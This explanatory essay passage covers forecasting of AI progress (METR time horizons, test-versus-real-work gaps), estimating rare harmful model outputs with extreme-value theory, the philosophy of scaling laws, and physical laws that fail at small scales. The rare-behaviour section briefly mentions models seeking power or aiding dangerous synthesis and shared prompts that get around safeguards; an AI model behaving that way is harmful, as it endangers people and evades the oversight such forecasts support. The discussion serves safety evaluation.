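A constant gap delays a forecast by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay is 20 months if horizons double every four months and 35 if they double every seven.

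If the gap between tests and real work widens over time, the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the horizon on tests. For example, if the test horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon every eight, the ratio between them doubles every eight months. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes on real work would then take 58 months to reach 40 hours, compared with 29 months if it doubled every four months.

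Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than predicted by extrapolating METR's chart or by the *AI 2027* scenario (a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress). The table above shows a similar result at 80%, but not at 50%. Doubling every four months would have multiplied horizons by 3.4 between March and October. The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, which is fairly close given how rough the estimates are, but the implied 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3.

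So the claim of a growing gap rests mostly on results at high success rates, which are the most sensitive to the mix of requests. In the example with b = 0.86, if the share of requests bound to fail rises from 10% to 15%, the 80% horizon falls by more than half even though the model hasn't changed. Such a rise is plausible because OpenAI found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. But researchers may also have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which would make progress look faster than it was.

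METR's tests give some evidence that the gap between models' performance on tests and on real work stays constant. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", or how much they shared features of real work such as changing conditions and mistakes that can't be undone. Todd explains that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. None of the tasks was as messy as novel research, though, so the result may not extend to the work that OpenAI's researchers delegate.

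For now, forecasters should assume a large gap between performance on tests and in real work, and leave open whether it is growing. OpenAI could help settle that question by giving successive models the same sample of old requests, so that changes in what people delegate to the models don't affect the comparison.

### Can errors in the test change the slope?

The strongest objections to METR's trend are about whether its errors are uniform. Kwa and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead in under a decade to AI agents that complete a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks.

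In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin replies that the size of the error probably varies with task length, because experts might save little time on very short tasks and a great deal on long ones. METR found most of the people who supplied the times through its staff's professional networks, and Witkin calculates that they made only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. They also lacked the context that an employee would have.

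Suppose an expert and a contractor both take one minute on the shortest task, but the expert takes one hour on the longest task and the contractor takes ten, with the expert's advantage growing steadily in between. The longest task is then 60 times as long as the shortest in experts' time, but 600 times as long in contractors' time. A horizon that doubles every 4 months in contractors' time would double about every 6 months in experts' time. Growth would still be exponential, but the gap between the two horizons would widen every year.

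Some of Witkin's own evidence suggests the opposite. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone familiar with the setup would therefore be much faster on these short tasks too. Without expert times for tasks of every length, we can't tell how much the slope would change, or be sure in which direction.

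Training data could also distort the trend. Witkin identified 35 of the suite's task families, and 21 of those had public tasks or solutions. Models may have memorised some answers, and newer models may have been trained on more of them. METR's published uncertainty doesn't cover any of this, because it comes from resampling the tasks and the models' attempts while holding the human times fixed.

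METR (2026) accepts several of these limits. It says that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, which keeps the test useful but could make progress on the suite faster than progress on work in general. It also reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, so a job's length may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI on that set.

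Witkin's argument undermines any forecast that depends on the exact doubling time. But he goes too far in concluding that the graph can't be fixed, since newer models complete tasks that older ones failed, regardless of how the tasks are timed.

### Work that no program can check

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests, but in a randomised trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers down on work that included many hour-long tasks. METR (2025) suggested that these results differ partly because it is easier to write tests for code than for a research plan. Even code that passes its tests can need a lot of repair before anyone can use it.

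Goals can also shift during real work, as Lee points out, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI observes that models with hour-long horizons haven't taken over even email, though most emails take less than an hour to write. The writer often knows things about the recipient that aren't in the request to the model.

Models have made some progress on tasks that need judgment, although METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This change in rating can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI's agents were also weak at a related kind of work, succeeding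 in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

Progress can also be slow on real work that is easy to score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. They had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that a 1% gain takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, but the estimate is very uncertain. A program measures the speed exactly, so the difficulty is finding ideas that others have missed. The speedrun's maintainer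 thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be integrated, but found many of them unoriginal.

### From a thousand queries to a million

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send many millions. A harmful answer that never appeared in testing could still appear every day after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this risk beforehand.

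For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model would show a given behaviour when asked once. This is more informative than recording one answer, which would almost certainly look the same whether the probability was one in a million or one in a billion. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate its probability directly by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token. Otherwise they have to estimate it by sampling many answers.

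The method then uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The theory concerns the largest values in a sample, which often follow a simple pattern even if the rest of the data doesn't. Jones and colleagues use this relation:

-ln(p) = K·n^(-k)

Here p is the highest probability among n queries, and K and k are fitted to the riskiest queries in the test. The formula is a power law in the number of queries instead of compute, and it has no floor.

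Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(-8), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^(-6). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
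| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not produce the behaviour. But a million queries would probably include one that produces it about once in 340 attempts, and a user who found that query could repeat it until the behaviour appeared.

The forecast is sensitive to the fitted slope. If the exponent shrinks by 20% per tenfold increase instead of 25%, the last row becomes about 1 in 1,200, and if it shrinks by 30%, about 1 in 110. Differences this small would be hard to detect from the few riskiest queries in a test.

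Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. Most of their forecasts of the highest probability of harmful outputs were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is much less precise than forecasts of training loss, but precise enough to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

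In these tests, the small and large sets of queries came from the same source, so the tests checked whether the extrapolation holds for more queries, but not whether queries in deployment resemble the tested ones. Users may write in languages the testers left out, give an agent access to new tools, or share a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards.

Suppose one deployed query in 100,000 uses a shared prompt that draws a harmful answer half the time. A test sample of 1,000 queries, even one taken from real traffic, has only a 1% chance of including such a query. A million queries would include about ten and produce about five harmful answers. The riskiest query would have a one in two chance of producing a harmful answer, instead of one in 340, and testers could not tell this from the other queries.

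A stronger test would compare a forecast made before release with what happens afterwards. Only the developer has the logs to do this on a large scale. The developer could also rerun the estimate each week on a sample of that week's real queries, which would detect a new kind of use once it was common enough to appear in the sample.

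## Are scaling laws explanations, principles or descriptions?

A scaling law is mainly a description. It can explain why one model has a lower loss than a smaller model made with the same recipe, but not why loss follows a power law. Scaling laws are less general than the laws of thermodynamics, which hold for every engine, because an exponent fitted to one recipe rules out nothing for another. Some researchers hope that deep learning will get laws as general as those of thermodynamics. A few constraints do hold far more widely than scaling laws, including one set by the entropy of the text, but they give a forecaster much less detail.

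### Einstein's two kinds of theory

In *What Is The Theory Of Relativity?*, an article for The Times of London, Einstein (1919) called most theories in physics constructive. A constructive theory derives the behaviour of a system from a hypothesis about its parts. In the kinetic theory of gases, for example, a gas consists of moving molecules, and its pressure comes from their collisions with the container walls. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises.

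A principle theory instead starts from a general fact of experience and derives what must be true of every process if that fact always holds. Thermodynamics starts from the impossibility of perpetual motion, which implies that an engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 - 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. A better engine could drive an ideal engine in reverse, returning all the heat to the hot side, and still have work left over, so the pair would be a perpetual motion machine. The argument doesn't depend on steam, pistons or molecules, so it also applies to engines that nobody has designed yet.

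Einstein thought constructive theories were more complete and adaptable, and principle theories more secure. Relativity, like thermodynamics, is a principle theory. In a letter from about 1917, he wrote that both do without a detailed model: "Therein lies their certainty but also their limitation."

Einstein recalls in *Autobiographical Notes* that soon after 1900 he gave up hope of building the true laws from known facts, and decided that only a universal principle like that of thermodynamics would give reliable results. The principle he found requires the laws of physics to take the same form for all observers in uniform motion. He called it a restricting principle, because it limits which laws are possible without settling which are true. For example, Newton's law of gravity has gravity acting instantly across any distance. Relativity doesn't allow this, so physicists could tell that the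 law needed replacing before anyone had a replacement.

Restricting principles can also guide the search for a constructive theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Einstein’s Philosophy of Science*, Einstein thought that physicists often tried to build constructive theories before they had enough constraints to narrow the options. Weinstein (2025) likewise argues in *Einstein Was Not a Flat Physicalist* that for Einstein the principles limit which models of the parts are acceptable, while the models stay open to revision.

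### Whether principles explain anything

Einstein wrote that when people say they understand a group of natural processes, they always mean that they have a constructive theory of them. Philosophers still disagree about this, mostly over special relativity, which implies that a fast-moving rod is shorter than the same rod at rest. Harvey Brown argues that the rod shortens because of the forces that hold it together, so the explanation has to come from a theory of matter rather than from the relativity principle. Michel Janssen replies that rods of steel, wood and glass all shorten by the same factor, so the explanation must lie in the structure of space and time rather than in the forces in any one material.

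Marc Lange argues more generally that principles can explain facts. If any possible force would have to conserve energy, that requirement explains why all actual forces do, including gravity and electrical forces. Otherwise, each force might conserve energy for its own reasons, and the agreement would be a coincidence.

Hestness and colleagues found power laws in four different fields, which raises a similar question about whether every learning system has to follow a power law or each field has one for its own reasons. A developer could expect a power law from an untried recipe if every system had to follow one, but otherwise the recipe might not have one. Nobody has yet found a requirement that would settle the question.

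### Laws that predict without explaining

A phenomenological law describes a regularity among observed quantities but not what produces it. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) distinguishes several ways philosophers have used the term. Nancy Cartwright uses it for laws that mention only observable things, not theoretical entities such as molecules. On a view that Siegel and Craver call a caricature, and that Ernst Mach may have held, the laws relate our perceptions rather than the things we perceive. Wesley Salmon's examples are mere correlations. John Stuart Mill used the term for any law that follows from more fundamental ones.

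Some of these laws explain and others don't. "The car stopped because the tank was empty" is a good explanation, even though it mentions only observable things. A correlation alone is not an explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but breaking the barometer wouldn't prevent it, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

The ideal gas law explains some things but not others:

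pV = nRT

Here p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is its absolute temperature and R is a constant. Warming a balloon from 20°C to 50°C with a hair dryer raises T from 293 to 323 kelvin, so at constant pressure its volume grows by about 10%. If the balloon pops, the law helps to explain why, since less heating would have meant less expansion. But it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in numbers. Siegel and Craver call the explanation of the pop etiological, meaning it gives the causes of an event. Explaining the expansion by how the molecules behave would be constitutive, meaning it shows how the parts of a system produce the regularity.

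A scaling law for a single recipe resembles the gas law. The developer sets the compute, which determines the loss, so the law can explain why the larger of two models has a lower loss. It also gives the loss either model would have had with twice the compute. It can't explain why the exponent is 0.15 rather than 0.30. Saying that larger models do better because of scaling laws repeats the observation, like saying a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep.

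Trends over calendar time are closer to the barometer. Keeping a finished model in storage for a year wouldn't improve it, so the release date doesn't cause ability. Curves that convert loss to test scores are a mixed case, since loss and score both result from training. As the HellaSwag comparison by Lourie and colleagues showed, a developer who lowers the loss on code by adding code to the training data can't rely on the old curve to predict the new score.

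### Why the exponents count as description

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) classes neural scaling laws as simple empirical laws, along with those of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm. Scientists found many such laws in data first and explained them later. Simon and colleagues say nobody yet knows why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. Several candidate theories exist, but none reliably predicts the exponent in advance across realistic settings.

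The comparison with Kepler overstates how general scaling laws are. Under his third law, a planet's orbital period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun, and the exponent is the same for every planet. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.2^1.5, or 11.9, Earth years, which it does. Scaling exponents, by contrast, vary from task to task. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites a range of 0.07 to 0.35 across the tasks that Hestness and colleagues studied. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 7 times as much data with an exponent of 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much with 0.07.

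Hooke's law is a better match. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the stretch, and this form holds for springs of many materials, but an engineer has to measure the stiffness of each one. Every spring also deforms permanently beyond some limit, which the law doesn't give.

The exponents in scaling laws are all fitted to data, but some other regularities in training have numbers that come from theory. Simon and colleagues describe one that concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the model's current parameters. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 - η·s. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and ends farther from it than it started. This limit, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, follows from the algebra and doesn't have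 to be fitted. In experiments that use the whole dataset for every step, sharpness typically rises to about this limit and stays there.

### The comparison with thermodynamics

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, compares a neural network with a steam engine, "perhaps the original *black box*". Physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics by carefully observing such machines, and Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs later derived those laws from the behaviour of particles. Roberts and Yaida argue that systems with very many parts often become simpler to describe as a whole. Deep learning has an advantage over nineteenth-century physics, because people built the networks and already know exactly how each part works.

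Simon and colleagues add evidence that different networks behave alike. Two common designs for image recognition perform about equally well when researchers match their compute, data and training recipes. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Many kinds of data also share statistical patterns, such as the power law that word frequencies follow across languages. If the details of a network often don't matter, a simple theory that ignores them may be possible.

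These are good reasons to look for such a theory, but they don't show that scaling laws already belong to one. In physics, the strongest cases of shared behaviour include shared exponents. Some fluids and magnets, for example, follow power laws with the same exponents near their critical points, even though they are made of different materials. Neural networks share the power-law form but not the exponents. Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of a network don't seem to obey any simple law, so the known laws are a selected set. They also cite work showing that the apparent similarity between networks' internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

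A network's parameters also differ from a gas's molecules. A gas is easy to average over because its molecules are much alike. But training, as Roberts and Yaida acknowledge, tunes a network's parameters very finely, and this tuning makes the network useful.

### What each law rules out

Suppose an inventor claims that an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin is 45% efficient. A physicist can say, without seeing the design, that either the claim or thermodynamics is false. Einstein wrote similarly that if a single conclusion of general relativity proved wrong, physicists would have to give up the theory.

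Suppose a developer claims to have beaten a scaling law. The made-up curve L = 1.80 + 1.20·x^(-0.15) gives a loss of 2.23 at a thousand times the smallest run's compute, and the developer reports 2.20 with a new optimiser. This result doesn't contradict the curve, which ruled out a loss of 2.20 only for runs that use the old recipe. The new optimiser may simply have lowered the coefficient.

Deep learning does have some true restricting principles. For example, suppose a very small network multiplies its input by a and then by b. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, a changes at a rate of -g·b and b at a rate of -g·a, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product a·b. It follows that a² and b² both change at a rate of -2·g·a·b, so a² - b² stays constant. If training starts with a = 3 and b = 1, the difference stays at 8, so the network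 can never reach a = b = 2, whatever the data. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in larger networks, which ordinary training with finite steps changes only slightly and in predictable ways. These principles constrain the parameters, but a forecaster can't use them to predict a future loss.

### The entropy bound and the fitted floor

The closest thing to a restricting principle for loss comes from information theory. Suppose that in some context the next token is "the" 70% of the time, "a" 20% and "his" 10%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of -(0.7·ln 0.7 + 0.2·ln 0.2 + 0.1·ln 0.1), or 0.80. This number is the entropy of the next token. A more cautious model that gives 50%, 30% and 20% has an expected loss of 0.89, and an overconfident one that gives 90%, 5% and 5% has 0.97. In general:

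expected loss = H + Σ p·ln(p/q)

H is the entropy, p is the true probability of each token, q is the model's probability for it, and Σ means adding up over all tokens. The sum can't be negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t - 1, so Σ p·ln(q/p) is at most Σ q - Σ p, which can't exceed 0 because the probabilities in each set add up to 1. The expected loss is therefore never below H, for any architecture, size or training method. (This is a mathematical theorem, while Einstein's principles were generalisations from experience, but it rules out outcomes in the same way.)

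The bound applies to the average loss over all text the source could produce, so a model may get a lower loss on a short test by luck or because it has already seen the test. The entropy also depends on how much preceding text the model can use, since more context makes the next token easier to predict.

The floor in a scaling law is a different quantity from the entropy of natural text, although Hoffmann and colleagues equated the two when they fitted a value of 1.69. The fitted floor is the number that makes the curve match the runs. It could be higher than the entropy because every run shares a limitation, such as an architecture that can't use distant context, or lower because the fit is poor. If a later model gets below the fitted floor, researchers have to refit the law, but the entropy bound still holds.

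If a model has a loss of 1.75 on a large, unseen sample of text, the entropy of that kind of text is at most about 1.75. Loss can't fall below the entropy, so it must stop falling somewhere, but training runs don't show where because they set no lower limit on the entropy. Natural text isn't perfectly predictable, so its entropy is above zero. A power law with no floor, like the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted, must therefore fail at some scale, because it would eventually predict a loss below the entropy.

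### Which scaling claims could turn out false

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak claim, that test error falls as a power law of compute, and a strong claim, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute the weak claim, for example if test error stopped falling, but not the strong one, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If the next model has no new abilities, supporters can still expect them in a later model.

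Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak claim uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss mainly as a sign of ability. Low loss is supposed to indicate ability because a model can predict text well only by compressing its regularities, and eventually by modelling the process that produced it. They find some support for this in a model trained on Othello moves, which represents the board internally and uses this representation when it plays. But they doubt that current tests can show which abilities a model has. People's scores on different intelligence tests are correlated, which suggests a shared ability, but nobody has shown that the same tests measure the same thing in a language model.

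The weak claim is harder to refute than they suggest. A law with a floor predicts that loss will level off, so a flattening curve counts against it only if the researcher fixed the floor in advance. They also put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but the compute law they cite in support, from Kaplan and colleagues, has an exponent of 0.050. When a large run misses its forecast, someone can blame poor tuning and keep the hypothesis. But evidence can clearly refute a forecast for a particular run with a stated recipe and margin of error, like the ones Marin registered.

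Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right that the vague version of the strong claim can't fail, but this is partly because they count an ability as emergent only if it was hard to predict. A successful forecast would therefore show that the ability wasn't emergent. However, events that are individually unpredictable can still follow testable laws. Physicists can't tell which atom in a piece of radium will decay next, but they can predict very accurately how many will decay in a year.

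A proponent of scaling could similarly forecast that, of 200 listed tasks on which current models do no better than guessing, a model with ten times the compute will do clearly better than guessing on at least 20. The proponent wouldn't have to name any of the abilities in advance, and one training run could prove the forecast wrong. It would be a good prediction to register before running the experiment, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend researchers do.

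### What still holds when the conditions change

Suppose a developer switches to a new architecture and adds a large amount of computer code to the training data. The entropy bound still applies, and its value is the same if the held-out text and the available context are unchanged, because it depends on the text the model has to predict and not on how the developer trained the model. If the held-out text changes too, the entropy changes to another unknown value.

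The old scaling law is much less help. Power laws with a floor have fitted many recipes, so it's reasonable to try that formula first. But the developer has to measure the coefficient, exponent and floor again, with runs of several sizes, because the old law's success is no evidence about their new values.

The developer can learn even less about the effect of the switch from a calendar trend, because the trend averages over the changes developers made in the past. This switch may be better or worse than most of them.

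With a good constructive theory, the developer could calculate the new exponent, and perhaps the scale at which the law would stop holding, from the properties of the new data and architecture. Such a theory would be the most useful kind of law for extrapolation, but riskier to rely on than the entropy bound. If it were wrong about how networks learn from code, for example, its forecast could fail at the first large run.

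## Why do some physical laws fail at small scales?

Physicists often know roughly where a law stops working because they know why it works. Many laws of everyday matter describe averages over huge numbers of atoms, molecules or electrons. They are accurate as long as the system is much larger than some microscopic length, such as the distance a molecule travels between collisions. That length usually doesn't appear in the law, so someone who had fitted the law only to large systems would see no sign that it fails for small ones.

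### Heat conduction in silicon

Fourier's law gives the heat flow between a hot and a cold surface:

q = k·ΔT/x

Here q is the heat flow per unit area, ΔT is the temperature difference, x is the distance between the surfaces, and k is the material's conductivity. Halving the distance doubles the heat flow. If this held however small the distance, a small temperature difference could drive a nearly infinite heat flow, which *Towards a microscopic understanding of phonon heat conduction* (2014) points out is impossible.

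In silicon, most of the heat is carried by phonons, vibrations that travel through the crystal rather like particles and scatter off one another and off defects. The average distance a phonon travels between scattering events is its mean free path. Fourier's law assumes that the distance the heat travels is much longer than the mean free path of every phonon, so that each one scatters many times. At shorter distances, some phonons cross without scattering, and less heat flows than the law predicts.

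Fourier's law can fail in silicon at distances of several micrometres, even though a standard estimate from silicon's heat capacity, sound speed and conductivity gives an average mean free path of only about 40 nanometres at room temperature. *Direct Measurement of Room Temperature Non-diffusive Thermal Transport Over Micron Distances* (2012) tested the law by crossing two laser pulses on a thin silicon membrane, which heated it in stripes. Under Fourier's law, the stripes should fade four times as fast when the spacing between them halves. The experiment used spacings from 25 down to 2.4 micrometres, and at spacings below about 10 micrometres the measured conductivity fell clearly.

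With a spacing of 10 micrometres, heat travels only 5 micrometres from a hot stripe to a cold one, which is still more than 100 times the estimated average mean free path. The average is misleading because phonons' mean free paths vary widely, and the phonons with very long ones carry a substantial share of the heat. Later experiments reached spacings of 28 nanometres. *Tutorial* (2021), a guide to the technique, says that phonons in silicon mostly travel without scattering at that spacing.

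At small scales, heat can flow more slowly or faster than Fourier's law predicts. Calculations in *Nondiffusive thermal transport from micro/nanoscale sources producing nonthermal phonon populations* (2017) show that a tiny heat source can lose heat faster than predicted if it mainly produces phonons with long mean free paths. *A new regime of nanoscale thermal transport* (2014) reports that packing tiny heat sources closer together than the mean free path brings the heat flow almost back to the level Fourier's law predicts.

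The mean free path therefore shows roughly where Fourier's law becomes unreliable, but predicting the size and direction of the error takes a fuller theory. Hua, Lindsay and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental demonstration of a generalized Fourier's Law for non-diffusive thermal transport*, derived a more general law from the equation for how phonons move and scatter. This law matched measurements outside the range of Fourier's law without any adjustable parameters.

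### Gas in a narrow channel

Engineers calculate fluid flow with the Navier-Stokes equations, which treat a fluid as a continuous substance with a density and velocity at every point. This works for a gas if its molecules collide with each other much more often than with the walls. The Knudsen number measures how well a channel meets this condition:

Kn = λ/D

λ is the mean free path of the molecules and D is the width of the channel. Engineers can calculate λ from quantities they can measure in a large container of gas:

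λ = (μ/p)·√(πRT/2)

For air at 20°C and atmospheric pressure, the viscosity μ is 1.8 × 10^(-5) Pa·s, the pressure p is 1.01 × 10^5 Pa, the gas constant R is 287 J/(kg·K) and the temperature T is 293 K. These values give a mean free path of about 65 nanometres.

Suppose a pressure difference drives air between two flat plates. The usual calculation assumes that the air touching each plate is at rest. But the molecules that hit a plate had their last collision about one mean free path away, where the air is moving, so the air slips along the plate. The simplest correction for slip multiplies the flow by 1 + 6·Kn.

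| Gap between the plates | Knudsen number | Extra flow due to slip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millimetre | 0.000065 | 0.04% |
| 10 micrometres | 0.0065 | 4% |
| 1 micrometre | 0.065 | 39% |
| 100 nanometres | 0.65 | Too large for the correction to be reliable |

At atmospheric pressure, an experiment with a 1-millimetre gap would be very unlikely to reveal any slip. But slip depends on the ratio of the mean free path to the gap width, not on the gap width alone. At a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, the mean free path is 65 micrometres, so air in a 1-millimetre gap behaves like air at atmospheric pressure in a 1-micrometre gap.

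Near a Knudsen number of 1, a trend in the flow rate reverses, and nobody could predict this by extrapolating the usual equations. Researchers often divide the measured flow by the flow they would expect if molecules collided only with the walls. The Navier-Stokes equations without slip predict that this ratio keeps falling as the gas gets thinner. *DSMC investigation of rarefied gas flow through diverging micro- and nanochannels* (2017) recounts that Knudsen and Gaede instead found a minimum at a Knudsen number of about 1. *Rarefied gas flow in functionalized microchannels* (2023) measured the same minimum in microchannels and found that the ratio approached a constant in very thin gas.

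### The strength of metals

Most metals consist of small crystals called grains. A metal bends permanently when dislocations, which are line-shaped defects, move through its grains. The boundaries between grains obstruct them, so a metal with smaller grains is usually stronger. In the early 1950s, Hall and Petch found this relation in iron and steel:

σ = σ0 + K/√d

σ is the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, d is the grain size, σ0 is the strength with very large grains, and K is a fitted constant. With values typical of copper (σ0 = 25 MPa and K = 0.12 MPa·√m), shrinking the grains from 100 micrometres to 1 micrometre raises the strength from 37 to 145 MPa.

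The usual explanation is that dislocations pile up at a grain boundary. A larger grain has room for a longer pile-up, which pushes harder on the boundary, so the next grain starts to deform under less outside force. *Atomic-scale simulations of nanocrystalline metals* cites arguments that grains smaller than about 20 nanometres have no room for pile-ups.

Metals with very small grains can also deform by grains sliding past each other along their boundaries. Sliding is difficult in a coarse-grained metal because stress builds up where each boundary ends, but it gets easier as the grains become nearly as small as the boundaries are wide. A metal deforms by whichever mechanism needs less stress, so once sliding becomes easier, the metal's strength stops rising and can start to fall. *Mechanical strength of atomic chains, surface skins, and nanograins* puts copper's maximum strength at grains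 of 10 to 15 nanometres and attributes the maximum to this change in mechanism.

For years, researchers disputed the experimental evidence for the fall in strength. Chokshi and colleagues first reported it in copper and palladium in 1989. In the late 1990s, *Atomic-scale modeling of the deformation of nanocrystalline metals* found the same effect in computer simulations, but reported that there was no unequivocal experimental evidence for it in metals free of pores. The best copper samples showed only signs that strength stopped rising at grain sizes below 15 nanometres. Softening also appeared mainly when researchers varied the grain size by repeatedly heating one sample, and not when they compared freshly made samples. Some early results may therefore have come from flawed samples.

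A formula discussed in *Implications of an analysis of the shear transformation of a zone* (2026) connects the maximum to the width of the grain boundaries:

τ = G·√((d1/d)·(1 - d0/d))

τ is the stress needed to start deformation, G is the metal's stiffness, and d1 is a constant length. The other length, d0, is about 4.9 times the boundary width. For grains much larger than d0, the second bracket is close to 1, which leaves the inverse square root of the Hall-Petch law. Setting the slope to zero puts the maximum at d = 2·d0. With a boundary width of 1 nanometre, that is 9.8 nanometres.

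At a grain size of 1 micrometre, this formula is only 0.25% below a pure inverse square root, and at 100 nanometres 2.5% below, so measurements on ordinary metals would have to be extremely precise to reveal d0. At 9.8 nanometres, the difference grows to 29%. The formula agrees with simulations, but researchers still need to test the predicted link to boundary width on materials where that width is known.

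Even the exponent in the Hall-Petch law is uncertain. Li, Bushby and Dunstan reviewed decades of data in *The Hall-Petch effect as a manifestation of the general size effect* (2015) and found that an inverse of grain size fits almost as well as an inverse square root. In the copper example, a curve of the form A + B/d that passes through the strengths at 10 and 100 micrometres stays within about 7% of the Hall-Petch curve between those sizes. At 1 micrometre it predicts more than twice the strength that the Hall-Petch curve does, and at 100 nanometres about seven times.

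Li, Bushby and Dunstan conclude that the Hall-Petch law is useful for interpolation, though no better than a smooth curve drawn by hand, and that extrapolating from it is "very dangerous". They also calculate overwhelming odds in favour of their alternative, a simple inverse law for the minimum strength. But the calculation assumes that if their law were wrong, each dataset would be as likely to fall below this minimum as above it. The Hall-Petch law doesn't imply that, so the odds are probably much too high. Their law also stops applying when grain boundaries start to slide.

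### The second law of thermodynamics

Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. A cup of hot coffee never warms itself by taking heat from the colder air, because random fluctuations are tiny in a system with so many particles. Martins, Malavazi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A brief introduction to fluctuation theorems* that the energy of a gas of N particles at a fixed temperature fluctuates by a fraction of about 1/√N. That is about 3 parts in a trillion for 10^23 particles, but about 10% for 100 particles.

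In small systems, entropy can therefore fall for a short time. Fluctuation theorems give the odds:

P(A)/P(-A) = e^A

P(A) is the probability that a process produces an amount of entropy A, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, and P(-A) is the probability that it consumes the same amount. If a process can only produce or consume exactly one unit, it produces it 73% of the time and consumes it 27% of the time, so it produces 0.46 units on average. If the amount is ten units, consumption happens only about once in 22,000 attempts, and at 100 units it is too rare for anyone to ever see.

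In 2002 Wang, Sevick and colleagues published *Experimental demonstration of violations of the second law of thermodynamics*. They held a microscopic particle in water with an optical trap, a focused laser beam that pulls the particle towards its centre. They repeatedly moved the trap through the water, recorded the particle's path each time, and calculated that some paths consumed entropy instead of producing it.

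Nieuwenhuizen and Allahverdyan (2002), in *Comment on "Experimental violations of the second law of thermodynamics"*, replied that the data confirmed the second law, because the law is about average entropy production. The fluctuation theorem guarantees that this average is positive. Each path that consumes an amount A of entropy has a counterpart that produces A and is e^A times as likely, so each pair adds a positive amount to the average. *Comment on "Experimental Demonstration of Violations of the Second Law of Thermodynamics"* added that the unusual paths came from ordinary thermal motion. If the particle was ahead of the trap's centre when the trap started to move, the laser pulled it backwards, and the calculated entropy production was negative.

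The 2002 experiment confirmed the fluctuation theorem only in a combined form that compares all entropy-consuming paths with all entropy-producing ones. Members of the same group tested the full theorem in *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (Carberry, Reid and colleagues, 2004). They suddenly tightened a stationary trap around a latex bead and recorded 3,300 paths. They then plotted the logarithm of P(A)/P(-A) against A, where A is dissipation, a quantity closely related to entropy production. The theorem predicts a slope of 1, and they measured 0.98 ± 0.04. Over very short times, positive and negative values of A were about equally common, but the average was always positive.

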